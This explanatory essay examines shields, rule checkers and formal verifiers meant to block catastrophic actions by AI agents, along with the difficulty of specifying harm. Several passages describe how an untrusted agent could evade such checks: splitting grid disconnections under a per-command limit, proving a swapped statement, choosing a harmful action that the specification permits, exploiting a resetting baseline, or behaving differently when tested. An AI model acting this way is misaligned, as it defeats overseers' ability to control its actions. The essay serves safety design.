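In the first test, even the unshielded agent did fairly well, because the rule more or less describes good play. In the other four, the shields cut violations by a factor of 7 to 23. AMBS had the lower violation rate in four of the five tests, though the gaps between the two shields are within the noise. *RECREG* earned more reward than the unshielded agent in Seaquest but much less in Safety Gym, where it scored 7.9 on PointGoal2 compared with the unshielded agent's 20.6. Training with either shield took about twice as long.

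These reductions are useful, but they don't come with a guarantee on the total risk. The proof requires the risk limits of all the steps to add up to no more than the overall limit. In these experiments each step had a limit of 0.01, and a game of Seaquest can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to 270. A total that high places no limit on a probability, which can't exceed 1. The paper acknowledges that setting the per-step limit freely gives up the formal guarantee.

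### When the action is a text

An Atari agent chooses among 18 actions, so a shield can examine each of them. A language model writes its actions as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts of 1,000 tokens is

50,000^1,000 ≈ 10^4,699

Even among short programs of a thousand tokens, there are too many possibilities for a pre-shield to list the permitted ones or for a backward search to work through them all. Treating each token as a separate action doesn't solve this, although 50,000 options would be manageable, because whether a token is dangerous almost always depends on the text around it. The shield would therefore have to treat every partial program as a separate state, and there are too many of those as well.

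The feasible arrangement is a post-shield, which examines only the program the agent proposes. It can ignore all other programs if it has a fallback known to be safe, such as doing nothing. *RECREG* already works this way, because it tests only the proposed action followed by the backup policy. The shield still has to predict what the program will do, and no algorithm can do that for every program. It can refuse any program it cannot analyse, or it can require the agent to submit a proof that the program is safe, as in some designs for guaranteed safe AI.

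### Rules checked before a tool call

The best-known rule systems for language-model agents avoid the prediction problem by checking each proposed tool call against a list of rules. A tool call is the agent's request to run code, send a message, pay a bill or do anything else outside the conversation.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In one example, a money transfer triggers a check on whether the recipient is a verified family member, and if not, the software asks the user. The software can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action or make the language model reconsider. The checks take only milliseconds.

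Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of those programs. In 58 of the other 89, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules did worst on side channels, such as a program's running time, which can leak secrets. They flagged only three of 25 programs in that category. The researchers read the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run, so about one block in six was unnecessary.

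Another test used an agent that controls a household robot. Without rules, the agent carried out as many as 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks used in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, the rules caught 87% of the risky code but missed 29% of the robot's hazards, and they kept a simulated car within the law in five of eight scenarios.

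Many organisations already have written rules, but not in a form that software can check. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to extract rules from documents such as company handbooks and the EU's AI Act and translate them into temporal logic. It sorts the rules by the kind of action they concern. When an agent proposes an action, *ShieldAgent* retrieves the relevant rules and establishes the facts they mention, for instance by searching the agent's history or asking another model yes-or-no questions. It then formally checks each rule.

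Each rule has a learned weight, and the software makes its final decision by comparing a weighted score for taking the action with one for not taking it. In principle, an action can therefore break a rule and still pass. Chen and colleagues chose this design because some of the extracted rules may be wrong, and treating them all as absolute could cause many false alarms. In one of their comparisons, GPT-4o checked the rules one at a time, raised an alarm at any violation, and wrongly flagged 15 to 18% of safe cases.

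*ShieldAgent* judged 90 to 92% of cases correctly, identified 90% of the broken rules, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. It took more than 30 seconds per case. GPT-4o, when given the whole policy, took six or seven seconds and was right about three quarters of the time. Chen and colleagues also let *ShieldAgent* guide a working web agent and measured the share of the agent's successful tasks that complied with the policy. On the software platform GitLab, that share rose from 23% to 51%, so almost half of the successful tasks still broke a rule.

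This falls far short of the guarantee a shield is meant to provide. The logic is exact, but some of the facts it uses come from language models, which make mistakes. False alarms also matter more for a catastrophe blocker than for an office assistant. If one case in 10,000 were dangerous, a false-alarm rate of 4.8% would mean about 480 needless blocks for each justified one. People would have to review all these blocks, which they couldn't do for actions that humans cannot assess.

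*VeriGuard* (2025) uses verified code generation to make agents safer. A proof can remove one source of error by showing that code meets its specification, but the specification itself may still be wrong.

### Forbidding an action or forbidding an outcome

Most of these rules describe the form of an action, such as a command that deletes files or a payment to a stranger. Predicting whether an action would lead to a catastrophic outcome requires a world model.

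Without that connection, a rule can flag harmless programs and miss harmful ones. One of the risks in Wang and colleagues' test was unsafe deserialization, in which a program unpacks stored data that an attacker may have rigged to run code. The rules flagged all 24 programs that unpacked data this way, but the data was a fixed, harmless object, and the researchers let all 24 run. For deletion, Wang and colleagues suggest a check that searches the code for a command such as "rm". That check would miss a program that destroys the same file by opening it for writing and saving nothing. They accept that tracing how data moves through a program would make another of their checks, on untrusted websites, more accurate. Even a perfect trace would not show whether anyone needed the file.

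Some rules that seem to concern outcomes rely on predictions a person made in advance. One of the robot's rules stops it from pouring water onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet, so it can water houseplants but cannot pour water on laptops. The software has no model of how water affects electronics, so a person had to work out what would happen and store the conclusion as a list.

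Computing the water tank's shield, by contrast, showed that closing the valve is dangerous when three litres are left. A rule system like *AgentSpec* would block that action only if somebody had already worked out the danger and written a rule for it. The main weakness of such systems for actions that humans cannot assess is that their rules cover only the dangers people have foreseen.

The same problem would arise on the power grid. If a rule limited how much load the agent could disconnect with one command, the agent could disconnect slightly less than the limit ten times in a row, and every command would pass. *AgentSpec* lets rules depend on the agent's history, so someone could add a limit on the total, but there would still be other ways to cause a blackout. A rule on the outcome would instead require the grid's frequency to stay within a safe range. It would block any series of commands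 that would push the frequency out of that range, provided that a model of the grid could predict which commands would do so.

Rules about the form of an action are enough when every route to a catastrophe requires one of a few recognisable actions. If a research agent can obtain DNA only through one ordering tool, disabling that tool stops it from ordering a pathogen. This also stops every useful order, so it bans a whole activity instead of blocking only catastrophic actions, though that may be the right choice for some agents.

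A blocker that judges software agents by outcomes needs a world model of everything their programs can affect, and no emulator of that exists. Wang and colleagues mention one attempt, ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate an action's likely results before the action runs. They object that ToolEmu's judgements are hard to interpret, that it has no means of enforcement, and that attackers could manipulate it.

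Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a more formal version. A language model would write the world model as a program in a language such as PRISM, based on the agent's observations. A verifier would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, which the language model would use to revise it. The agent would then act, gather new observations and repeat the process. This is a research agenda that has not yet been tested in experiments. The verifier could find a conflict between the program and the specification, but only observations can show whether the program matches the world. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse robot that has learned mostly in the main corridor. Its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. Delgrange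 proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has gathered enough data about it.

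## Guaranteed safe AI and its verifier

The designers of a shield try to work out the safe actions for every state before the agent starts, which is infeasible when the actions are programs or research plans. In guaranteed safe AI, most of the work can wait until the agent proposes an action. A verifier then checks only that proposal, and the agent can supply the proof that the proposal is safe.

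Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. Each component has to meet a condition:

- The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This can be a proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on the truth as the computer does more work.
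- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible it is an over-approximation.

A proof shows that the probability of a violation is zero in the model, while weaker guarantees give a nonzero probability. An expert's informal argument that the system is safe does not count as a guarantee, however good it is.

### From the agent to the world

In this design, when the research agent orders synthetic DNA, the order goes to the verifier instead of the supplier. The verifier uses the world model to work out what the sequence could do and compares the result with the specification. If it can establish that the risk of harmful use is below the limit, it releases the order and keeps a record of the proof. Otherwise it blocks the order. The verifier therefore stops dangerous orders and also harmless ones that nobody has proved harmless. The shield for Atari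 games had the opposite default and allowed any action it had not found to be unsafe.

The definition also allows a verifier to check the agent once instead of checking each output. This is much harder for a large neural network, so checking outputs looks more realistic. A useful compromise is for the agent to output a simple controller. The verifier approves the controller once, and the controller then acts as fast as it needs to.

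A shield belongs to the same broad family. Its extra computation ensures that a safe action is always available inside its winning region, whereas a verifier that rejects a proposal provides no alternative.

Guaranteed safe AI also resembles "boxing", an older idea for confining a powerful AI by limiting its channels to the outside world, for example by cutting off its internet access or letting it only answer questions. Boxing doesn't examine what goes through a permitted channel, so a tightly boxed agent whose only channel is a DNA order form could still order a pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues would instead block outputs based on their content. Operators can still add a box, since the guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent is confined or how it was trained.

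### Finding a proof and checking one

The design relies on the fact that checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Anyone can check that 83 × 97 works, however the numbers were found and whether or not their source is trustworthy.

Each line of a formal proof has to follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so a program can check the proof line by line without analysing its overall strategy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. People then have to understand the checker and the statement it has confirmed, but not the proof or the system the proof is about.

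Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much the two tasks can differ. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's model Claude, working largely on its own, took 11 days to write a version in the proof language Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Nobody will read all of it or needs to, because a computer can check proofs written in Lean.

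An untrusted agent can therefore supply both the action and the proof certificate. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. A hostile agent gains nothing by submitting a false proof unless the checker has a bug. Anyone with a copy of the checker can repeat the check, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues think certificates could help parties that distrust each other, such as the signatories of a treaty.

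The agent must not control the statement it has to prove, though. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) warns that when an agent writes specifications as well as proofs, a successful check doesn't establish that the agent has preserved the intended claim. An agent asked to prove that its order is harmless could instead prove that the order contains only the letters A, C, G and T. Even if the statement is fixed, the agent chooses which of the actions that provably satisfy it to submit, so it can look for a harmful one that the specification allows.

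### How strong the guarantee is

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests its developers think of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random to cover more cases |
| 4 | Invents new inputs in response to the system's outputs, trying to make it fail ("fuzzing") |
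| 5 | Does the same while also watching the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples inputs in a way that would cover all of them if it ran forever |
| 7 | Adds the search methods of level 5, so that it tries the likeliest failures first |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered when it stops |
| 9 | Gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold in the world model; a proof that the probability is zero also counts |
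| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Ordinary testing falls short for catastrophes. A system that fails once in a million runs has a 37% chance of passing a million independent tests without a failure. It takes about three million clean runs to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, and only if real use resembles the tests. An agent that can tell when it is being tested breaks that assumption. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would eventually find every failure, but overseers can't tell at any given moment whether it has.

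Level 10 is unattainable for most actions that humans cannot assess, because the proofs will be too long. Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, since people can rely on the checker. A shield with an absolute guarantee is already at level 9, because the probability of a violation in its model is zero.

### A certificate worked through

Control engineers often prove safety with a *barrier function*, a formula that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. A toy version of the power grid shows how it works.

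Let x be the difference, in hertz, between the grid's frequency and its target. The grid starts with x between −0.1 and 0.1, and the specification says that x must never reach 0.5 in either direction. The agent proposes a controller that removes a fifth of the deviation every second. According to the world model, unpredictable changes in supply and demand also shift the frequency by some amount w, which is never more than 0.05 in either direction. So each second

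next x = 0.8x + w

With the controller, the agent submits this barrier function:

B(x) = x² − 0.09

B is zero or negative when x is within 0.3 of the target and positive outside that range. The verifier checks three things:

1. *B is never positive at the start.* The largest starting deviation is 0.1, and 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08.
2. *B is positive in every unsafe state.* The smallest unsafe deviation is 0.5, and 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.
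3. *If B is not positive now, it won't be positive a second later.* The deviation is at most 0.3, so the next one is at most 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.29, and 0.29² − 0.09 is about −0.006.

The grid therefore starts inside the range and can never leave it, and every unsafe state lies outside. This holds for any length of time and every possible sequence of disturbances, although the verifier has not simulated any of these sequences. The range serves the same purpose as a shield's winning region, but it contains infinitely many states, and nobody had to list them.

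Suppose the agent had instead proposed a controller that removes only a twentieth of the deviation each second. If the disturbances all pushed in the same direction, x could pass 0.5 within 12 seconds. No valid barrier function exists for that controller, so the agent could not get it approved however persuasively it argued.

In this example a person could find B by trial and error, but a real grid has thousands of variables. Finding a barrier function for it could take an enormous search, and even checking the three conditions becomes difficult, so the agent would also have to supply proofs that they hold.

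A similar certificate works when some risk is unavoidable. The agent supplies a function V that is never negative and is at least 1 in every disaster state. The verifier checks that, from any state, the average value of V at the next step is no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching disaster is then at most the value of V at the start. If that value is 0.001, the risk is at most one in a thousand over the whole run. This keeps risk from accumulating beyond that bound, as it can under a shield that allows a fresh risk at every step.

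Like a shield's guarantee, both certificates depend on the world model. If a power station failed and shifted the frequency by 0.12 hertz per second, the grid could pass the limit in eight seconds even though the proof would still be valid.

### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, the obvious objection was the amount of work that proofs take. The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the system's innermost part). According to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), it has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and its proofs are roughly 200,000 lines long. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) reports that the work took about 22 person-years, while other accounts give 20.

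AI has changed this quickly. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes the verification of xv6, a small kernel of 6,657 lines, with Claude's help. The work took 102 days, including building the method from scratch. The researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and they wrote instructions for the AI agents that were about three times as long as their paper. The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of code, compared with about 22 for seL4. It is longer partly because it covers the kernel down to its compiled bytes, but length matters much less when no person has to write or inspect the proof. In cryptography, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* reports the full verification of a library in 11.4 hours for $467, after people had supplied a description of what its main functions should do and a trusted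 set of mathematical facts.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the broadest result so far. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it a stream of odd inputs. Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems, each stating that the test program will finish normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. The work took a few weeks, and Claude fixed some bugs along the way.

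A test tries some of the possible inputs and the theorem covers all of them, which is a big step up. But the theorems leave a lot out:

- They cover the parts of each library that the test programs use, and other parts may still have bugs.
- They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.
- A program that finishes normally can still give the wrong answer. A library that unpacks compressed files could return the wrong contents without crashing.

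Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic published the specifications for those.

Other projects have begun to fill these gaps. Most desktop computers have x86 processors, and in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reported a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went well beyond ruling out crashes. Their AI agents proved that the code of the Signal messaging protocol has several of the security properties its users rely on, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read old messages. The proof has about 6.5 million lines and rests on specifications and a description of the processor, about 26,000 lines in all, that people have to trust. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the trusted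 part in less than two working weeks but would need about nine years to read the proof.

Errors in what people have to trust can still make the result wrong. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists what its proofs depend on, including two programs that translate the code into Lean, the Lean checker, and a specification that matches the official standard. The proofs don't cover leaks through a program's running time. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) adds the compiler, which could introduce a flaw after the proof is done. These gaps matter in practice. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of the compression library zlib. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application's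 own code but exposed two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run.

Dalrymple and colleagues expected in 2024 that AI would do most of this work. They outlined a specialist AI for it, trained only on mathematics and computer science so that it would have little information about the outside world. Claude, which produced the recent proofs, is a general-purpose model with a great deal of that information. This difference doesn't affect whether the proofs are valid, as long as the checker is sound and people control the specification.

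The more serious limit for a catastrophe blocker is that the world models in these proofs describe processors, operating systems and programming languages, which engineers designed and documented. Making proofs easier to produce therefore helps most with agents that write software. It would also help with a grid agent, since engineers know the physics. It does little for the DNA order, because a model of what a new sequence does in a body is missing.

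### Are some actions impossible to verify?

Some critics object that making proofs easier to produce can never be enough, because general verification is provably impossible. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem). Rice's theorem extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, and "never does anything harmful" is such a property.

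In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) apply a version of the argument to AI. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and *trusted* if people assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

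Their proof builds a program that the system can't judge. Call the system A and the program G. G takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A at work, and follows these rules:

- If the record is a genuine run in which A concludes that P always stops, G runs P on the same two inputs and then gives a different answer from P's.
- Otherwise, G stops immediately.

If A is accurate, G always stops, because it only runs programs that A has correctly judged to stop. If A had concluded that G always stops, someone could give G its own code and the record of that conclusion, and G would have to give an answer different from its own. That is impossible, so A can never reach this conclusion. But people who trust A can follow the argument and see that G always stops, and so solve a problem that A cannot.

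Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to programs that may enter harmful states. The same construction works against an improved version of A. The problem also remains under a time limit, because for any limit, some question has a short proof but takes an accurate and trusted system nearly the whole time to answer.

The theorem is correct, but it barely limits a catastrophe blocker. When an accurate verifier answers "don't know", the blocker vetoes the action. No harmful program gets through, though the blocker also stops some harmless programs that the verifier can't approve. Panigrahy and Sharan say that their result concerns the worst case and that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

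The agent can also write programs that are easy to verify. If a program repeats a calculation until the answer settles, it may be impossible to prove that it will ever stop. If the agent adds a limit of 1,000 repetitions, and each one is sure to finish, the proof is trivial. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend designing for verification by dividing a system into parts with a separate proof for each, and by replacing neural networks in important places with conventional software that AI has written and verified. The designers of seL4 made verification easier by keeping the kernel very small, but the *Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* notes that complicated parts such as memory management therefore sit outside the kernel and are not covered by the proof. The 123 libraries suggest that the theoretical barrier seldom matters in practice, since their programmers mostly did not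 write them with proof in mind.

Self-reference could still matter in one practical case, when an agent proposes to upgrade the verifier. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent proof system of the usual kind can't prove its own consistency. The old verifier therefore can't certify that a replacement with the same or stronger rules will never prove a falsehood, so people would have to decide that on other grounds.

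### What the agent gives up

An agent that may take only actions it can prove safe can't take a safe action if it fails to find the proof in time. How much this limits the agent depends mainly on the kind of work it does.

For software, the loss is shrinking as proofs become easier to produce. It is also smaller than the difficulty of full verification suggests, because a catastrophe blocker doesn't need a proof that a program is correct. If an agent tests its code on an isolated computer, a single proof that nothing can leave that computer would cover every program the agent runs there, including programs that don't work. The agent would need further proofs only to use a program elsewhere.

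An agent on the grid that has to act within a second can't wait 11 hours for a proof, so it has to get a controller approved in advance and stay within what that controller allows. Doing nothing can also be unsafe on a grid, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trusted backup that can take over when the main system has to stop. They also suggest approving an agent's plans for a limited period and then verifying again, which makes each proof easier. The specification would then have to require that the agent is still in a safe position when the period ends, since otherwise it could start something in the last minute that leads to a blackout.

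An over-approximate model causes the verifier to block more safe actions, because an action that is dangerous in the model cannot be proved safe, however long the search runs.

The research agent would probably lose the most. Dalrymple and colleagues ask it for a demonstration that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit, not for certainty. But a model of biology can best predict the effects of sequences that resemble well-studied ones, and it has to allow for a wider range of effects when a sequence is less familiar. The verifier would therefore tend to pass familiar orders and stop new ones, which are presumably why anyone would run the agent.

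## Specifying catastrophe

Even if proofs become easy to produce, someone must still define catastrophe mathematically. A blackout can be defined in a few lines, but the best attempts so far to define mass harm in general leave the hardest choices to whoever applies them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

| Level | Specification |
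|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges evaluates the system |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI system interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | A formula that AI has put together from parts, all of which people have audited |
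| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for broad safety properties, which take great effort to write |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |

The water tank's rules are at level 3. A catastrophe blocker's specification can leave out most of what people want, so it doesn't need to be at level 7. But an agent with wide powers can do harm in more ways than a few simple rules cover, so its blocker probably needs a specification from levels 4 to 6.

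### A rule that fits on one line

As in the barrier-function example, let x be the difference in hertz between the grid's frequency and its target. The specification is

G(−0.5 < x < 0.5)

If the overseers accept some risk, they can limit the probability of a violation instead:

P(F(x ≤ −0.5 ∨ x ≥ 0.5)) ≤ 0.001

where ∨ means "or". Meters measure x all the time, so nobody needs to argue about whether the grid has obeyed the rule.

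Even so, a steady frequency is not quite the same thing as a grid without blackouts. When supply falls short, disconnecting customers brings the frequency back up, so an agent could obey the rule perfectly while cutting off a city. The specification therefore needs a second line, such as

G(d < 0.01)

where d is the share of demand that has no power. It also needs lines for voltage and for the load on each cable. Engineers can write all of these because they know how grids fail.

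Frequency is a *proxy* here, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it once something optimises against the proxy. This problem is known as Goodhart's law.

An agent has less incentive to exploit flaws in a blocker's specification than in a reward, because once it satisfies the specification completely, it gains nothing by satisfying it further. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to be bounded for this reason. The agent still has some incentive, though, because its reward can favor harmful actions that the specification permits. If disconnecting a city is the cheapest permitted way to hold the grid frequency steady, an agent rewarded for low costs will tend to find it.

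### Attempting the hard case

A rule against mass harm can look just as short:

for every action a, P(N(a) ≥ 1,000) ≤ ε

N(a) is the number of people whom action a harms. No instrument measures N(a) directly. To calculate it, a verifier needs a definition of harm, a criterion for when an action causes harm, and a limit on how far into the future to count.

Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so applying the rule requires a very detailed world model. Designers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm even when they know all the facts.

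*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm formally, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite it as a possible starting point. Philosophers had made so little progress on defining harm that one of them, Ben Bradley, called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed dropping it.

The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car carrying a man named Bob comes upon a stationary car. Bob would need ten seconds to take over, and the crash is eight seconds away, so the car steers into the safety fence and Bob is hurt. The model has five variables:

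- C is 1 if a stationary car blocks the road.
- F = C, so the self-driving car steers for the fence if the road is blocked.
- FH = F, so it hits the fence if it steers for it.
- CH is 1 if C is 1 and FH is 0, so it hits the stationary car unless it has hit the fence.
- O is the outcome for Bob. It is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car.

With C = 1, the equations give F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5.

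The next step is to define causation. An action, rather than some alternative, causes an outcome, rather than a different one, on three conditions:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. Switching to the alternative would have led to the different outcome, if necessary while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. The cause contains no superfluous parts.

Holding variables fixed matters when avoiding one harm would have led to another. If the car had not steered for the fence, it would have hit the stationary car, and Bob would have been worse off. But if CH is held at its actual value of 0, changing F to 0 gives O = 1, so steering for the fence caused Bob to be hurt rather than unhurt.

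Harm then depends on a *default utility*, the level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An action harms a person if:

- **H1:** the outcome is worse than the default; and
- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

*Strict harm* adds a further condition:

- **H3:** simply switching to that alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left the person at least as well off.

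If the default is that Bob is unhurt, steering for the fence harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have led to a worse crash. Bob disagrees, saying that the car could have alerted him and he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, he did suffer strict harm. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the dispute is about which options the model should include.

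### Harm compared with doing nothing

ARIA gives a simpler form as an example in its 2026 programme thesis: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. One way to write it is

P(harm if the agent takes action a) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε

This form suits a blocker because doing nothing always passes and can serve as the fallback. It also avoids blaming the agent for events it didn't cause, such as earthquakes. Its weakness is that it misses harm from omissions. If a power station fails and the grid agent leaves the backup generators idle, the agent has done nothing, so the difference is zero and the rule permits the blackout.

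Under the definition from Beckers and colleagues, whether inaction counts as harm depends on the default. Batman does not harm Robin by deciding not to give him a set of golf clubs, because Robin had no reason to expect them. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States but not in a country without tipping. For the grid, the natural default is that people have power, so leaving the generators idle counts as harm. Preventing that harm takes a backup controller, because a veto can't start the generators.

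Comparing an action with doing nothing can miss harm that would have happened anyway. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees die either way, so the bombing adds no harm by that comparison. The formal definition counts it as harm, and as strict harm, because it can hold fixed the fact that the rebels didn't kill these people.

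A blocker can also make the opposite mistake and forbid an action that prevents greater harm. For example, a grid operator may have to disconnect 100,000 homes to save the rest of the country. ARIA's form rightly permits this. A blocker that vetoed every action meeting H1 and H2 would forbid it, just as it would forbid the car from steering toward the fence. To permit the disconnection, the blocker would have to veto only strict harm, and its verdict would then depend on whether the model listed a better option that spared the homes.

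An agent can also exploit a baseline that resets at every step. If it disables the grid's protective equipment on Monday and a cascade of failures begins on Tuesday, the blackout will then happen even if the agent does nothing, so all its actions on Tuesday look harmless. A verifier with a good model could catch this on Monday. If it doesn't, the designers can still compare the outcome with a world in which the agent never started, but estimates of that world become more speculative the longer the agent runs.

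The choice of baseline can change the verdict, as a medical example shows. Half of all untreated patients die of a disease. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the others, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have a 20% death rate, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures harm against a default action, which here is no treatment. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares all three options at once.

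| Measure | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in death rate compared with no treatment | −30 points | −30 points |
| Patients harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0% | 10% |
| Patients harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

The 10% are patients who would have recovered without Treatment 2. The 16% are patients who died after Treatment 1 but would have been cured by Treatment 2, which is four in five of those who died. The last figure counts everyone Treatment 2 kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. A 15% limit would allow both treatments under the first two measures and neither under the third.

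Richens and colleagues object that the rival definition makes harm too easy to find, because it leaves so much freedom in what to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues reply that under Richens and colleagues' definition, a default action can never count as harmful, even if a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing their own definition's default utility, and they regard disagreement about it as legitimate. On a power grid, even "doing nothing" is ambiguous. It could mean freezing every setting, handing over to the backup controller or never having installed the agent.

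For mass harm, a verifier also has to combine the harm to many people. A specification for a catastrophe blocker should limit the probability that N is large, as the formula above does, rather than the average of N. The obvious method is to multiply each person's harm by its probability and add up the results, but this gives one certain death the same total as a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. A less serious defect for catastrophes, which *Quantifying Harm* points out, is that the total ignores who suffers. A policy that harms 1,000 people at random gets the same total as one that harms 1,000 members of a single poor minority.

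Calculating any of this becomes intractable as the causal model grows. Beckers and colleagues don't expect this to matter in practice, because the models they have in mind have few variables. That's reasonable for a court case about one car, but not for a program that could affect millions of people in different ways. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete.

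### Flaws that nobody knows about

Critics of provably safe AI have raised an objection that applies even to software, where the definitions should be easiest. Suppose an agent's program sends a sequence of requests, each of them ordinary, to a database on somebody else's server. The server runs an old version of the database software with an undiscovered flaw, and this sequence triggers it.

A proof that the program never crashes or leaks its own data doesn't show that it can't cause a catastrophe, because the proof covers only the program itself. The specification would have to rule out damage to everything the program can reach. The verifier would then need a model of every way the rest of the world can break, including ways nobody has found. It can't hold the code of every server on the internet. A rule that the program must affect nothing outside itself would solve the problem but make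 the program useless.

The same problem is worse for DNA. People with enough access could copy a server exactly and test it, but nobody can do that with a human body. A sequence could also do harm indirectly, through interactions that no biologist has thought of.

Much of this difficulty lies in the world model. "No server loses its data" is a short rule, but the model lacks a description of how each server responds. An over-approximation, in which an unverified server may do anything when it receives a message, can fill this gap. The verifier would then block all requests to such servers, which today make up most of the internet. The obvious remedy is to verify the servers too. If a server's owner has proved that no sequence of requests can corrupt it, the agent's program no longer has to be harmless to it. This could work for software as proofs become easier to produce, but nobody can re-engineer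 human bodies to make them provably safe against every sequence.

The objection is also weaker if the blocker only has to prevent catastrophes. The blocker can let a program corrupt one database, but it has to stop a program that would corrupt a million at once. Limiting how many outside machines a program may contact would help a lot with that.

### Rules that don't need a list of dangers

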